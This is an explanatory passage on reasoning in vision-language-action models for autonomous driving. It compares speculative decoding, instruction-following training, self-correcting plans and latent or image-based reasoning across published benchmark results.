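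That speed is also hard to reconcile with the public model. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (Dinh, Khan and Salim, 2026) measured 34 tokens per second for the 10-billion-parameter version on an H100, a data-centre processor. That is about 29 ms per token, 17 times as long as NVIDIA's figure. NVIDIA probably timed one of its smaller research models or used heavily optimized software. Without such software, the public model would take about half a second to write an average reason of 17 tokens, and the car would travel 5 metres in that time.

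### Drafting the reasons with a smaller model

A language model normally runs once for every token it writes. Speculative decoding reduces the number of times a large model has to run by having a small draft model guess several tokens in advance. The large model can check all the guesses in a single run because it doesn't have to generate them one at a time.

In the crosswalk scene, suppose the large model on its own would write "Yield to the pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk ahead". If each word counts as one token, the process might go as follows.

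1. The draft model proposes "Yield to the car ahead".
2. The large model checks the proposal and accepts "Yield to the", the longest part that matches its own choices.
3. It replaces "car" with "pedestrian" and discards the rest. One run of the large model has produced four words.
4. The draft model continues from "pedestrian", perhaps with "stepping onto the crosswalk ahead". The large model accepts all five words.

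The large model has generated nine words in two runs. If it always picks its most likely token, as it did in these tests, the final text is exactly what it would have generated on its own. The method therefore saves time without changing the reasoning that the action decoder receives.

Each round takes the time of one large-model run plus the drafting time. If a round produces L tokens on average and drafting takes c times as long as a large-model run, the speedup is approximately L / (1 + c). With the best draft model, each round produced about 7.4 tokens on average across 290 test clips. Drafting took about 0.7 times as long as a large-model run, which gives a speedup of about 4.3.

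Dinh and colleagues report a roughly fourfold reduction in reasoning time, but they calculated this figure from the formula and didn't time the complete system. Their throughput of 148 tokens per second is the measured rate of 34 multiplied by the speedup. On these estimates, generating an average reason would take about 0.12 seconds instead of 0.5.

The paper's own change accounts for only a small part of the fourfold speedup. The draft model takes as input vectors that the large model has already computed. The paper changes how the draft model encodes the positions of image tokens, so that it attends less to the images and more to the car's recent motion and the words already written. On the validation clips, this change raised the speedup from 4.15 to 4.30 for EAGLE-3, an existing type of draft model, and from 3.79 to 4.39 for a second type. A further stage of reinforcement learning made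 almost no difference.

The large model accepted about 80% of the draft's guesses for opening words such as "the car is", but only about 50% around words such as "slowing" or "yielding". The decision was the hardest part to guess, which is encouraging for a driving model, because a decision that the draft could always predict from routine would depend little on the details of the current scene.

### From Alpamayo 1.5 to 2 Super

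The later public models score better than Alpamayo 1 on NVIDIA's internal tests. The open-loop test has 1,434 challenging samples, and the closed-loop test has 913 scenes.

| Model | Parameters | Open-loop error, best of six | AlpaSim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 |

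The large improvement is from Alpamayo 1 to 1.5, which have the same number of parameters. NVIDIA describes Alpamayo 1.5 as post-trained with reinforcement learning, but it also has a newer base model and accepts navigation guidance, so the table can't show which change mattered most. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times the size of 1.5, but its open-loop error is only half a centimetre lower, and the ranges of their closed-loop scores overlap. None of these results includes a version without reasoning.

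NVIDIA separately scores the quality of the reasoning text on unfamiliar scenes. Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 0.414, and the general-purpose model GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. A model can evidently explain driving scenes well without being trained to drive, so a high reasoning score is weak evidence of how the model would drive.

All three models are meant to run in data centres, where developers can use them to train and grade smaller models for cars.

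### AlpaGym, AlpaJudge and Alpamayo 2 Edge

The reinforcement learning in the Alpamayo-R1 paper scores single planned paths. AlpaGym, a later training framework built on AlpaSim, scores continuous driving, where the model has to deal with the results of its own earlier actions. The other road users are learned models that can react, which removes the main weakness of the 75-scene test. NVIDIA recommends starting with a simple reward that combines progress along the route with penalties for serious safety failures. Developers can add terms for comfort, lane keeping or distance from a reference path.

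None of those terms concerns the reasoning text. When training rewarded only half of the output in the ablation on the small model, the text improved but the path lagged behind. Here, the text could lag instead, so developers who want readable reasons need a separate way to grade them. NVIDIA's tool for this is AlpaJudge, a model calibrated against human judgments. One variant compares the text with a reference explanation, as the original critic did. The other needs no reference, which makes it useful in simulation, where the car may reach situations that no annotator has labelled.

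NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, the first member of the family designed to run in the car. Released in November 2026, the model has a language model of 2 billion parameters and, like its predecessors, a separate action decoder. Its developers used AlpaJudge to evaluate its reasoning, select useful training examples and provide rewards.

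Closed-loop training in AlpaGym improved the model's driving performance by 48.9% over the best checkpoint without it. This comparison isolates the effect of closed-loop reinforcement learning much better than comparing Alpamayo 1 with 1.5 does, but it doesn't test the effect of reasoning, since the model can reason with or without this training. If NVIDIA measured the improvement in AlpaSim, as it did for the earlier models, some of the gain may come from the model adapting to the simulator it was trained in.

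Alpamayo 2 Edge generates a reason only when one is needed, which saves computation on routine stretches of road but leaves engineers without an explanation for some of the car's decisions. If the model misses a pedestrian and classifies the scene as routine, it may generate no reason for a decision that engineers would especially want to understand.

The model takes 160 to 190 ms to turn camera images into a trajectory on DRIVE AGX Thor, NVIDIA's computer for vehicles, even with optimized software and a draft model for speculative decoding. A car moving at 10 m/s travels 1.6 to 1.9 metres in that time. The delay is well over the 100 ms that NVIDIA gave as the typical limit when it presented Alpamayo-R1.

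## SimLingo and Counterfactual VLA: training the trajectory to follow language

A model can receive NVIDIA's agreement reward even if its text only predicts a path that the images already determined. Two other projects tried to give language more control over the path. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to follow external instructions. In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a model to criticize and revise its own plan before producing a trajectory.

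### One scene, several instructions

SimLingo is a small VLA, with about 1 billion parameters, from the self-driving company Wayve and the University of Tübingen. It drives in the CARLA simulator using a front camera, the car's speed and a route. It writes any text first, then computes the whole path in one further pass. The path consists of two sets of points, one spaced a quarter of a second apart to set the speed and the other spaced a metre apart to set the steering.

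Developers often create instructions by describing what a recorded driver did. Renz and colleagues point out that a model can then infer the action from the image alone. If drivers always brake in the crosswalk scene and the instruction always says "slow down", the model can learn to brake without using the words. The robot model OpenVLA-OFT showed a similar weakness, succeeding in only 0.4% of tasks designed to catch this shortcut, according to *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026).

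Renz and colleagues address this with action dreaming, which pairs one scene with several instructions and a different trajectory for each. The crosswalk scene could produce these examples.

| Instruction | Trajectory to predict | Safe to execute? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Brakes before the crosswalk | Yes |
| Speed up | Accelerates over the crosswalk | No |
| Change to the left lane | Moves sideways at 10 m/s | Depends on where the pedestrian and other cars will be |
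| Drive towards the pedestrian | Reaches the pedestrian's position | No |

The image is the same in all four cases. A model that ignores the words will predict the same trajectory each time, so it can match at most one of the four.

Software generates the trajectories without driving them.

1. It loads a saved moment from the simulator, including the positions and speeds of nearby road users.
2. It changes the car's pedals, target speed or route. A new route may lead into another lane or even onto the pavement.
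3. A simple model of vehicle motion computes where the car would go, while everyone else follows their recorded movements.
4. The software checks for collisions and labels the instruction as safe or unsafe, with a reason if it is unsafe.

Half of SimLingo's training samples came from this procedure. A flag in the prompt sets how the model treats the instruction. When the flag is on, the model should predict the matching trajectory even if following it would crash the car, since the trajectory won't be executed. When the flag is off, the model should reject unsafe instructions.

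### Obedience on paper and in the simulator

Renz and colleagues tested instruction following in a town they had kept out of the dreaming data, comparing SimLingo with a version trained only on the simulator's ordinary navigation commands. The success rates come from the results table in *SimLingo* (2025).

| Instruction | Without action dreaming | With action dreaming |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 56.5% | 92.5% |
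| Slow down | 22.6% | 84.9% |
| Reach a target speed | 19.4% | 86.8% |
| Change lanes | 3.2% | 83.0% |
| Drive towards an object | 21.0% | 58.5% |
| Average | 24.5% | 81.1% |

The paper's text gives a smaller improvement, from 28.2% to 73.0%, and does not explain the discrepancy. The test was probably small, because every percentage in the table is consistent with 62 examples per category for the first model and 53 for the second. Those counts would also mean that the two models were not tested on exactly the same examples. But the gain is too large to be due to chance.

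This was an open-loop test with a lenient rule for lane changes. A prediction succeeded if it ended closer to the dreamed endpoint than to the original driver's endpoint. If the lanes are 3.5 metres apart, a path that drifts only 1.8 metres towards the new lane would pass.

*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in closed loop, with no other traffic and every light green, so the model had no safety reason to refuse. SimLingo completed none of the lane changes requested in words, even with the prompt that tells it to prioritize instructions. In its default mode, it still made 84% of left turns and 80% of right turns. The dreaming data may explain part of the failure, because Renz and colleagues left out lane-change examples in which the car was already changing lanes. The data therefore gave the model little chance to learn how to finish the manoeuvre.

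*Language2Drive* (You, Fan et al., 2026) uses a harder test, running each scene twice with opposite instructions, both feasible, such as turning left and going straight at a junction. A model that always turns left would complete half of these instructions but no pairs. SimLingo completed 30 of 384 individual instructions (7.8%) and 2 of 192 pairs (1.0%).

Those requests included tasks SimLingo had never been trained to do, such as parking in numbered spaces and visiting places in order, on maps it had not seen before. When You and colleagues applied looser criteria, SimLingo passed 49% of individual requests and 36% of pairs, so many of its failures were probably incomplete attempts rather than cases where the words had no effect.

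### Driving with and without commentary

By default, SimLingo also generates a commentary before each action, describing what the car should do next and why. For the crosswalk scene, it might generate "Follow the route. Slow down due to the pedestrian crossing in front of you."

The labels for this commentary have the unusual advantage of stating what actually determined the driver's speed. The driver in SimLingo's training data is a rule-based program that sets its speed according to a particular object ahead, and the labelling software reads that object from the program's own calculations. Kim and colleagues call this kind of explanation introspective. But it explains the choices of the program that SimLingo imitates, and SimLingo can learn to repeat the explanation while choosing its own speed on some other basis.

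Renz and colleagues tested the effects of training on language and of writing commentary while driving. The table gives closed-loop results on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive.

| Version | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No language training | 84.7 ± 1.5 | 64.7% ± 3.2 |
| Trained on commentary | 84.6 ± 0.4 | 65.0% ± 0.6 |
| Trained on commentary and questions | 84.4 ± 1.4 | 64.9% ± 2.2 |
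| Full SimLingo, commentary switched off | 84.4 ± 1.8 | 64.8% ± 2.4 |
| Full SimLingo, commentary first | 85.1 ± 1.0 | 67.3% ± 2.1 |

These success rates are well above AutoVLA's 57.7%, but they differ little across the five versions. Writing the commentary first raised the driving score by 0.7 points and the success rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about five routes. Renz and colleagues report no statistically significant improvement, and they suspect that commentary needs more suitable training data to help.

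The last two rows compare the same trained model with and without its commentary, which neither the EMMA nor the Alpamayo-R1 experiments did. Language training may have helped SimLingo, but the model drove about as well without writing anything. Action dreaming may have helped slightly, since the full model has the best average, but that difference is also within the variation between training runs.

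### A plan that the model can revise

Counterfactual VLA, from NVIDIA, UCLA and Stanford, is similar in size and design to Alpamayo-R1. Its meta-actions describe speed ("Keep Speed", "Decelerate", "Wait"), turning, and lane changes over the next 6.4 seconds, with start and end times. In the crosswalk scene, the model might proceed as follows.

1. It proposes "Keep Speed" from 0 to 6.4 seconds, going straight and staying in its lane.
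2. It writes either "Action:", which leads directly to the trajectory, or "Thinking:", which starts a reflection. Here it writes "Thinking:".
3. It reasons that a pedestrian is stepping onto the crosswalk and that keeping speed would risk a collision.
4. It revises the plan to "Decelerate" from 0 to 5 seconds and "Wait" from 5 to 6.4 seconds.
5. It generates six trajectory tokens, which a decoder expands into 64 waypoints.

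The project's website, *Counterfactual VLA* (2026), shows a real output of this kind. The model first plans to accelerate toward a roundabout where a pedestrian is crossing, then plans instead to slow down and wait.

The reasoning is counterfactual because it concerns what would happen if the car followed the first plan. The model describes the likely outcome in a sentence without simulating it, and the description may be wrong.

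### Finding plans worth correcting

To learn this, the model needs examples of bad plans followed by good corrections. Peng and colleagues collected these examples from the mistakes of an earlier version of the model that proposed meta-actions but never reflected on them.

That version produced six trajectories for each training scene using its own meta-actions, then six more using the correct ones, which software had extracted from the recorded drive. The researchers kept a scene if the best trajectory from its own meta-actions was more than 0.5 metres from the recorded path on average and the correct meta-actions reduced that error.

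If the error in the crosswalk scene is 3.0 metres with "Keep Speed" and 0.4 metres with "Decelerate", the plan was clearly at fault, so the scene is useful. If the error stays at 3.0 metres with "Decelerate", the fault lies elsewhere and correcting the plan wouldn't help. If the error with "Keep Speed" is only 0.3 metres, there is little to correct.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which also wrote most of AutoVLA's labels, then wrote the reflections. Given the video, the faulty plan and the correct plan, it explained in at most 80 words why the faulty plan needed changing. It was instructed not to hint that it knew the right answer. These reflections are again rationalizations, because the model explained a correction that had already been made.

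Training used about 200,000 such examples. The model learned to write the reflection and the corrected plan, but the researchers excluded the faulty plan from the training objective so that the model wouldn't learn the same mistakes.

The model learns when to reflect from its training examples, without a reward or difficulty label. All the examples that involve a plan use the same prompt, but only those with a faulty plan continue with "Thinking:". The model therefore learns which scenes and plans tend to need correction. After the first round of training, it reflected in 15% of test scenes, more often in those where its errors were large. Peng and colleagues then collected new mistakes from this model and trained again, which reduced the share to 8%.

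Counterfactual VLA also tried writing reflections for every scene instead of only the selected ones. In a version that received the route, this raised the rate of reflection from 22% to 67% and slightly worsened the best of six trajectories.

### What reflection added

The table shows results without route information. All tests were open-loop and used NVIDIA's private data. A collision means the predicted path crosses another road user's recorded path at the same time.

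| Version | Error, best of six | Error, average of six | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.928 m | 1.828 m | 2.44% | 7.20% |
| Meta-actions without reflection | 0.841 m | 1.622 m | 2.24% | 6.25% |
| With reflection, first round | 0.765 m | 1.561 m | 1.91% | 6.01% |
| With reflection, second round | 0.765 m | 1.503 m | 1.94% | 5.83% |

The paper's headline figures, 17.6% less error and 20.5% fewer collisions, come from comparing the last row with the first. The second-round model had 9% less error and 13% fewer collisions than the version with meta-actions but no reflection. With route information, those reductions were 6% and 11%.

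Part of even this smaller gain came from extra training on difficult scenes rather than from reflection. To separate the two effects, Peng and colleagues tested the first-round model when it was forced to always reflect or never reflect, and trained another model on the selected scenes without the reflections.

| Version | Error, best of six | Error, average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-actions without reflection | 0.841 m | 1.622 m |
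| Same, plus training on the selected scenes | 0.791 m | 1.504 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, never reflects | 0.790 m | 1.489 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, chooses | 0.765 m | 1.561 m |
| Counterfactual VLA, always reflects | 0.932 m | 2.114 m |

About two thirds of the first-round improvement in the best-of-six error remained when the model wasn't allowed to reflect. Reflection reduced that error by a further 2.5 cm but increased the average error by 7 cm. This may be because the model reflects in only some of its six attempts, which would make the paths more varied, so the best one improves while the typical one gets worse. The average may matter more, since a car can follow only one path. Peng and colleagues don't give collision rates for the forced versions, so it's unclear how much of the safety gain came from reflecting.

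Forced reflection clearly did harm because the model changed plans that were already good. In one published failure, it had correctly planned to stay in its lane on a straight road, then switched to the left lane on the grounds that it "appears less congested". In another, it was waiting for a car that had cut in, but wrongly attributed the wait to a red light and revised its plan to stay stopped for the full 6.4 seconds. The human driver moved off after about 4.5 seconds.

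### Following an instruction versus using one's own reasons

SimLingo receives instructions as input and generates its own commentary. In the earlier notation, p(a | c, x), the instruction is part of x and the commentary is c. Changing the instruction tests whether the model follows it, while changing only the commentary tests whether the path depends on the model's own reasoning.

Suppose a model receives the instruction "slow down" in the crosswalk scene, writes that it will slow for the pedestrian, and brakes. When the instruction changes to "speed up", it accelerates, so it follows the instruction. Now suppose an experimenter restores "slow down" but replaces the model's commentary with "Increase your speed because the traffic light is green". The model may still brake, because its input still includes the original instruction and the image of the pedestrian.

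Action dreaming doesn't prevent a model from ignoring its own commentary. It varies the instruction while the image stays the same, so a model that ignores instructions makes errors in training. But no training example varies the commentary while the image and instruction stay the same, so a model can ignore its commentary without making more errors. The Bench2Drive results are compatible with SimLingo doing this, but also with a model that uses its commentary when available and can drive without it otherwise. Researchers have also asked SimLingo causal questions about scenes, but correct answers wouldn't show whether it uses its commentary to drive. Editing the model's own text, as Manalu and colleagues did with AutoVLA, would test this directly.

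Counterfactual VLA comes closer to passing such a test, at least for part of its reasoning. When Peng and colleagues gave the version without reflection the correct meta-actions, its best-of-six error fell from 0.841 to 0.483 metres. The scene was the same, so the trajectory must depend on the meta-actions. But the experiment didn't test the explanation the model writes between its first plan and its revised one. The model might correct its plan mainly from the images and write an explanation that fits. Testing this would require replacing the explanation and checking whether the revised plan changed.

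Dependence on internal reasoning doesn't bring obedience, either. Counterfactual VLA can follow its own meta-actions closely, but it takes no requests from passengers.

### What an unsafe instruction should do

A car should not follow every instruction. If a passenger says "keep going" as a pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk, the car should brake. You et al. define the right behaviour as an appropriate safe response, which may be a refusal, a fallback or a restricted version of the request. *Vision and Language* (2026) suggests treating instructions as "soft constraints" that must satisfy traffic rules and that the system rechecks as the scene changes. In this case, the car could stop, explain why, and continue once the crosswalk is clear. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) also makes refusal an explicit decision, and considers how strongly the passenger asks and whether they change their mind.

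Xie and colleagues tested SimLingo on 150 routes with instructions that were dangerous to follow in the situation. One instruction was to "stay in your lane and keep speed at 8 m/s" with an obstacle ahead. SimLingo had 66 collisions in its default mode and 166 with the prompt that prioritizes instructions. With the prompt that prioritizes safety, it still had 60. Some of the apparent caution may also have been inability, since a model that can't change lanes on request will also avoid unsafe lane changes.

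The paper's own model, SafeDriveVLA, generates one of three words before its action tokens. "Strict" means carrying out the instruction at once, "cautious" means following it while yielding to hazards, and "fallback" means overriding it. For "keep going" at the crosswalk, the best choice would probably be "cautious", because only the timing is wrong. The model also receives a prediction of how the scene would develop if the car simply obeyed. It had 38 collisions on the same routes. In the test without traffic, it completed 64% of left lane changes and 72% of right lane changes.

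The mode word works as a very short chain of thought. Xie and colleagues checked its effect by inserting each word in turn. When a vehicle blocked the road ahead, "fallback" kept the car almost still, while "strict" and "cautious" made it try to move forward. So the path in that scene depended on the word, even when the word was wrong.

Avoiding a crash is also easier than finding a useful alternative. You et al. gave six models a small set of requests that were unsafe or impossible to carry out. The models responded correctly in only three trials, all of which called for a refusal. They failed all 24 trials that called for a fallback or a restricted version of the request.

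## LCDrive and FutureSightDrive: reasoning without words

SafeDriveVLA shortens its reasoning to a single word. Other groups have dropped words altogether, and their models reason in vectors, candidate movements or images.

One motive for reasoning without words is speed. Guo and Su (2026) point out in *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* that training happens once, but generating text takes time at every frame. A model that replans ten times a second and writes 72 tokens each time has to generate 720 tokens a second. The public Alpamayo 1 model generated 34 tokens a second on a data-centre processor.

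Words are also a coarse way to describe a street. "The pedestrian is about to cross" gives neither a position nor a time, and at 10 m/s a timing error of half a second means a position error of 5 metres. Tang and colleagues add that the categories used in language differ from those needed for driving. A rubbish bin and a stalled car have little in common in meaning, but a planner has to avoid both as obstacles.

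### Candidate movements and their outcomes

LCDrive, from NVIDIA, the University of Texas at Austin and Stanford, reasons by trying out movements. Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving*. Its language model has only 0.5 billion parameters and receives images from two front cameras. The final path consists of 64 action tokens, one for each tenth of a second, chosen from a vocabulary of 1,024 short movements.

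Before it generates that path, the model alternates between two kinds of token. Ten action tokens propose a movement for the next second. Two world-model tokens then predict the resulting scene. These are vectors that summarize where the nearest road users, up to 64 of them, would be relative to the car if it made the proposed movement. The model continues in this way for five seconds, which completes one branch, and then generates a second branch with the first in its context. The full sequence is

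[images, motion history, current scene, branch 1, branch 2, path]

Each branch has 5 × (10 + 2) = 60 tokens, so the reasoning takes 120 tokens in all.

In the crosswalk scene, suppose the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead and 2.5 metres to the right of the car's centre line, walking left at 1 m/s. The first branch might keep the car's speed at 10 m/s.

1. Ten action tokens move the car forward 1 metre each. The world-model tokens for this second should place the pedestrian, at the end of it, 20 metres ahead and 1.5 metres to the right.
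2. Ten more tokens cover another 10 metres. The pedestrian should now be 10 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the right.
3. After the third second, the pedestrian should be 0 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the left, which is inside the car's outline. This candidate ends in a collision.

The second branch might brake at 2 m/s². The pedestrian would then be 9 metres ahead after three seconds. After five seconds, the car would have stopped 5 metres short, with the pedestrian 2.5 metres to the left and out of its way. The final path can draw on both branches, though no rule makes the model favour the safe one.

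### Learning to propose and predict

Training begins with a model that plans without reasoning. A frozen copy of such a model samples two paths for each scene, and LCDrive learns to reproduce them as its proposals. Software moves the car along each proposed path, calculates the recorded road users' positions relative to it, and encodes these positions as target vectors. The training loss is the error on all action tokens, including those of the recorded path, plus 0.1 times the squared distance between predicted and target vectors.

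The recorded road users never react to the car, as with SimLingo's dreamed trajectories. LCDrive therefore learns how a scene changes with the car's position, but not how a person or another driver would respond to the car's movement.

In the last stage, Tan and colleagues apply GRPO with eight outputs per scene and, as in Alpamayo-R1, do not divide by the standard deviation. The reward is the negative of the ADE, with no term for collisions, and training adjusts the proposals as well as the final path. Tan and colleagues call this closed-loop reinforcement learning, but it is open-loop in the usual sense because the reward only compares a prediction with a recording.

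### LCDrive against text and no reasoning

Tan and colleagues trained LCDrive on 39,072 clips (87 hours) and tested it on another 23,758 (53 hours). About 30% of the clips show ordinary driving, and the rest are split equally among 14 more specific situations. The errors are averages over six sampled paths.

| Reasoning | Average error | Off-road within 2.5 s | Off-road within 5 s | Collision within 2.5 s | Collision within 5 s |
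|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.762 m | 1.75% | 5.28% | 0.35% | 2.21% |
| Text | 1.650 m | 1.39% | 3.01% | 0.28% | 0.91% |
| Latent, before reinforcement learning | 1.668 m | 1.27% | 3.54% | 0.32% | 1.59% |
| Latent, after reinforcement learning | 1.626 m | 1.22% | 3.29% | 0.29% | 0.84% |

Both kinds of reasoning did clearly better than none, but they differed little from each other. LCDrive's average error is 2.4 cm lower than the text model's, but the text model leaves the road less often within five seconds.

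The two models also had very different training. The Alpamayo-R1 team pretrained the text model on a private dataset more than 100 times as large as LCDrive's, then fine-tuned it on about ten times as much reasoning data. Only LCDrive had reinforcement learning. LCDrive kept up with far less data, which is impressive, but the comparison can't show which medium is better.

In the paper's table, the text model has a lower error than LCDrive in 9 of 15 situations, although the paper's discussion gives LCDrive the lower error in all 15. The 9 include scenes with pedestrians and cyclists (1.66 m against LCDrive's 1.71 m) and scenes where another car cuts in (1.88 m against 2.39 m). The cut-in result is surprising, because predicted scenes should help with that kind of interaction. Both models average 1.78 m over the 14 specific situations, so LCDrive's overall lead comes from ordinary driving.

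Another experiment in the paper suggests that perception limits this small model more than reasoning does. When given the true recent positions of the other road users, a version without any proposals had an error of 1.393 m, 37 cm lower than the plain model's. LCDrive's reasoning and reinforcement learning together reduced the error by 14 cm.

The evidence for faster inference is weak. LCDrive uses 120 reasoning tokens, while the text model averaged 71.8, with a maximum of 252. Tan and colleagues report no latency in milliseconds. At the 1.75 ms per token that NVIDIA reported for Alpamayo-R1, 120 tokens would take 210 ms and 72 would take 126 ms. Versions with 24 to 72 latent tokens also beat a model without reasoning, but the researchers tested them only with the true positions of other road users as input.

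The LCDrive paper also examines whether the model uses its proposals. In a version with true positions and reinforcement learning, the final path lay 0.58 m on average from the nearer proposal and 0.75 m from the recorded drive. The paper concludes that the model relies on its proposals and refines them. However, the two proposals lay only 0.35 m apart, closer to each other than the final path was to either. One network produced all three from the same images, so some closeness would follow even if the final path ignored the proposals. Because proposals and paths share a vocabulary, an experimenter could easily test the conclusion by replacing "keep speed" with "brake" in both proposals and measuring how far the final path moves.

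### Planning from a predicted image

A model can also reason by drawing what it expects to happen. *FutureSightDrive* (Zeng, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, which researchers at Alibaba's mapping company Amap and Xi'an Jiaotong University built from a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters. They added image tokens to its vocabulary, each standing for a small piece of a picture, so the model can generate an image the same way it generates a sentence. A separate decoder turns the tokens into pixels.

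During pretraining, the model learns to answer questions about driving scenes and predict future camera frames. To discourage physically impossible images, it learns to draw the future lane lines first, then boxes around future objects, and finally the complete frame. When planning, it combines all three in a single front-view image, with the lane lines in red. It then generates waypoints from this image and the current camera images. The paper compares this waypoint step to inverse dynamics, which means working out the movement that leads from one state to another.

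For the crosswalk scene, FutureSightDrive's predicted image might show a pedestrian in the middle of the lane, marked with a box. If the image shows the scene one second ahead, the pedestrian would be 21 metres away for a car that brakes gently and 20 metres away for one that doesn't. The model learns from recorded frames, which show the results of what the driver did, so its predicted image already reflects a decision about how to drive. Unlike LCDrive, it predicts one future instead of comparing several.

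The picture is only 128 by 192 pixels so that the model can generate it quickly. If its width covers a 70-degree field of view, a pedestrian 21 metres away would be about 11 pixels tall. The picture also shows nothing to the sides of the car or behind it.

Zeng and colleagues compared four kinds of reasoning in an open-loop test on nuScenes, without giving the model the car's speed or recent motion. One kind, image-and-text reasoning, combines a future frame with written descriptions of objects.

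| Reasoning | Average distance error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 m | 0.58% |
| Text | 0.97 m | 0.53% |
| Image and text | 0.98 m | 0.50% |
| Image with lanes and boxes | 0.96 m | 0.40% |

Image reasoning hardly changed the distance error but reduced collisions by 31%, compared with about 9% for text. On 6,019 test samples, the average collision rates correspond to roughly 35 collisions without reasoning, 32 with text and 24 with images. An advantage for images over text is plausible, since an image preserves positions that a sentence would lose, but a difference of eight samples is weak evidence for it.

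All four versions had the same pretraining, so the table isolates the effect of the reasoning step better than most comparisons in this field. Pretraining reduced the distance error from 1.22 m to 0.98 m, and drawing the image before planning reduced it by only another 2 cm. Drawing the image had the larger effect on the collision rate, which fell from 0.67% to 0.58% with pretraining and then to 0.40% with the image.

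There is also some direct evidence that the path depends on the image. In a few examples, the researchers gave the model the correct navigation command while it drew the image and a wrong one while it planned. The path stayed closer to the correct route than it did without the image. These are selected examples with no success rate, but they vary the image and the command separately, which a comparison of average scores doesn't do.

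### LatentVLA and its successor

LCDrive needs labelled boxes around other road users, and FutureSightDrive uses annotated lanes and objects. *LatentVLA* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) learns from unlabelled driving data, so it needs no language labels. According to a summary on daily.dev, the method follows an approach in which an encoder compares successive observations and compresses the change between them into a code from a fixed set. A decoder must then reconstruct the later observation from the earlier one and the code. In the crosswalk scene, one code might come to represent how the view changes as the car brakes.

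A 3.8-billion-parameter vision-language model learns to predict these codes, and a 50-million-parameter network learns to imitate it. LatentVLA then combines the small network's knowledge with an existing planner. It scored 92.4 on NAVSIM. iPad, one of the planners it builds on, scores 91.7 by itself in a table in *ChainFlow-VLA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), so the latent actions may have added less than a point.

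The same table lists AutoVLA at 89.1 and FutureSightDrive at 85.1, but their training and planners differ too much to rank text, images and latent codes by these scores. ChainFlow-VLA itself generates no written reasoning and uses only a language model's hidden states to correct candidate paths. It scored 93.6 when trained on the smaller of two data splits and 94.85 when trained on the larger, level with the recorded human drivers at 94.8.

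The LatentVLA team later rewrote its paper around a different method. The new version, *FLARE* (Xie, Sima and colleagues, 2026), replaces the action codes with predicted features of a future frame, meaning the vectors that a pretrained vision network would compute from that frame. The team tested several prediction targets with supervised training on NAVSIM.

| Prediction target | Score |
|---|---|
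| None | 83.4 |
| Pixels of the future image | 84.7 |
| One feature vector for the whole image | 85.9 |
| A feature vector for each part of the image | 86.9 |

Predicting features helped more than predicting pixels, perhaps because pixels also vary with lighting and other details that don't matter for planning. Keeping the features separate for each part of the image raised the score by another point, so the model seems to benefit from learning where things will be. But FLARE's planner doesn't take the predicted features as input. Predicting them only shapes the network that the planner and predictor share, much as EMMA could benefit from reasons it wrote after the path. FLARE therefore shows that predicting the future is useful training, but it gives little evidence about whether a model should reason while it drives.

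### OneVL: the same model with text and latent reasoning

*Xiaomi OneVL* (2026) offers the strongest comparison so far, because its baselines all use the same 4-billion-parameter vision-language model. One baseline writes only the path, and another writes its reasoning first. Three more use latent methods originally developed for language tasks.

OneVL adds the same string of placeholder tokens to the end of every prompt. The model attends to the camera image as it processes the placeholders, so their vectors still differ from scene to scene. It processes the whole string in parallel with the rest of the prompt and then generates the path. During training, one additional decoder reconstructs the written reasoning from the vectors and another predicts the camera frames 0.5 and 1 second later, which trains the model to encode this information in the vectors. Neither decoder runs when the model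 drives.

| Benchmark | No reasoning | Text | OneVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM (score) | 87.5 in 4.5 s | 88.3 in 6.6 s | 88.8 in 4.5 s |
| ROADWork, construction zones (ADE) | 16.0 pixels in 4.7 s | 13.2 pixels in 10.7 s | 12.5 pixels in 4.7 s |
| Impromptu, unusual scenes (ADE) | 1.46 m in 4.2 s | 1.42 m in 6.8 s | 1.34 m in 4.0 s |
| Alpamayo-R1 data (ADE) | 3.27 m in 3.1 s | 2.99 m in 3.5 s | 2.62 m in 3.2 s |

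Reasoning in text helped on every benchmark, most of all in construction zones, where it reduced the error by 18%. OneVL did slightly better than text reasoning and took about as long as the model takes without reasoning. The three older latent methods did worse than text reasoning on all four benchmarks, and worse than no reasoning on NAVSIM and Impromptu.

Removing the words does not help by itself. OneVL's lead over the text baseline may come from its extra training on future frames, which the baseline did not have. Giving a text model the same training would show how much of the lead comes from the latent format. Latent reasoning also seems fragile without something concrete to predict. *LaST-VLA* (2026) describes unsupervised latent reasoning as prone to collapse, and trains its latent vectors to match features from models of geometry and video. Xiaomi's model card for *OneVL* reports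 that the model's NAVSIM score falls from 88.84 to 67.13 without its staged training. Among the newest models, *GeoVLDrive* (2026) predicts future depth and identifies at most one road user that matters to the plan. The carmaker XPeng also uses compact tokens instead of sentences.

All the times in the table are too long for a moving car, which covers 45 metres in 4.5 seconds at 10 m/s. Most of OneVL's time goes into generating the path token by token. A small network that outputs the path directly cuts the total to 0.24 seconds, in which the car travels 2.4 metres. Text reasoning would increase that 0.24 seconds by a far larger proportion than it increases 4.5 seconds.

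### Can a decoder make the reasoning readable again?

An engineer can check a sentence such as "yield to the pedestrian" against the scene and the path, but a vector has to be translated before anyone can check it this way. The sentence may still not be the real cause of the braking, which experiments that edit a model's text can reveal.

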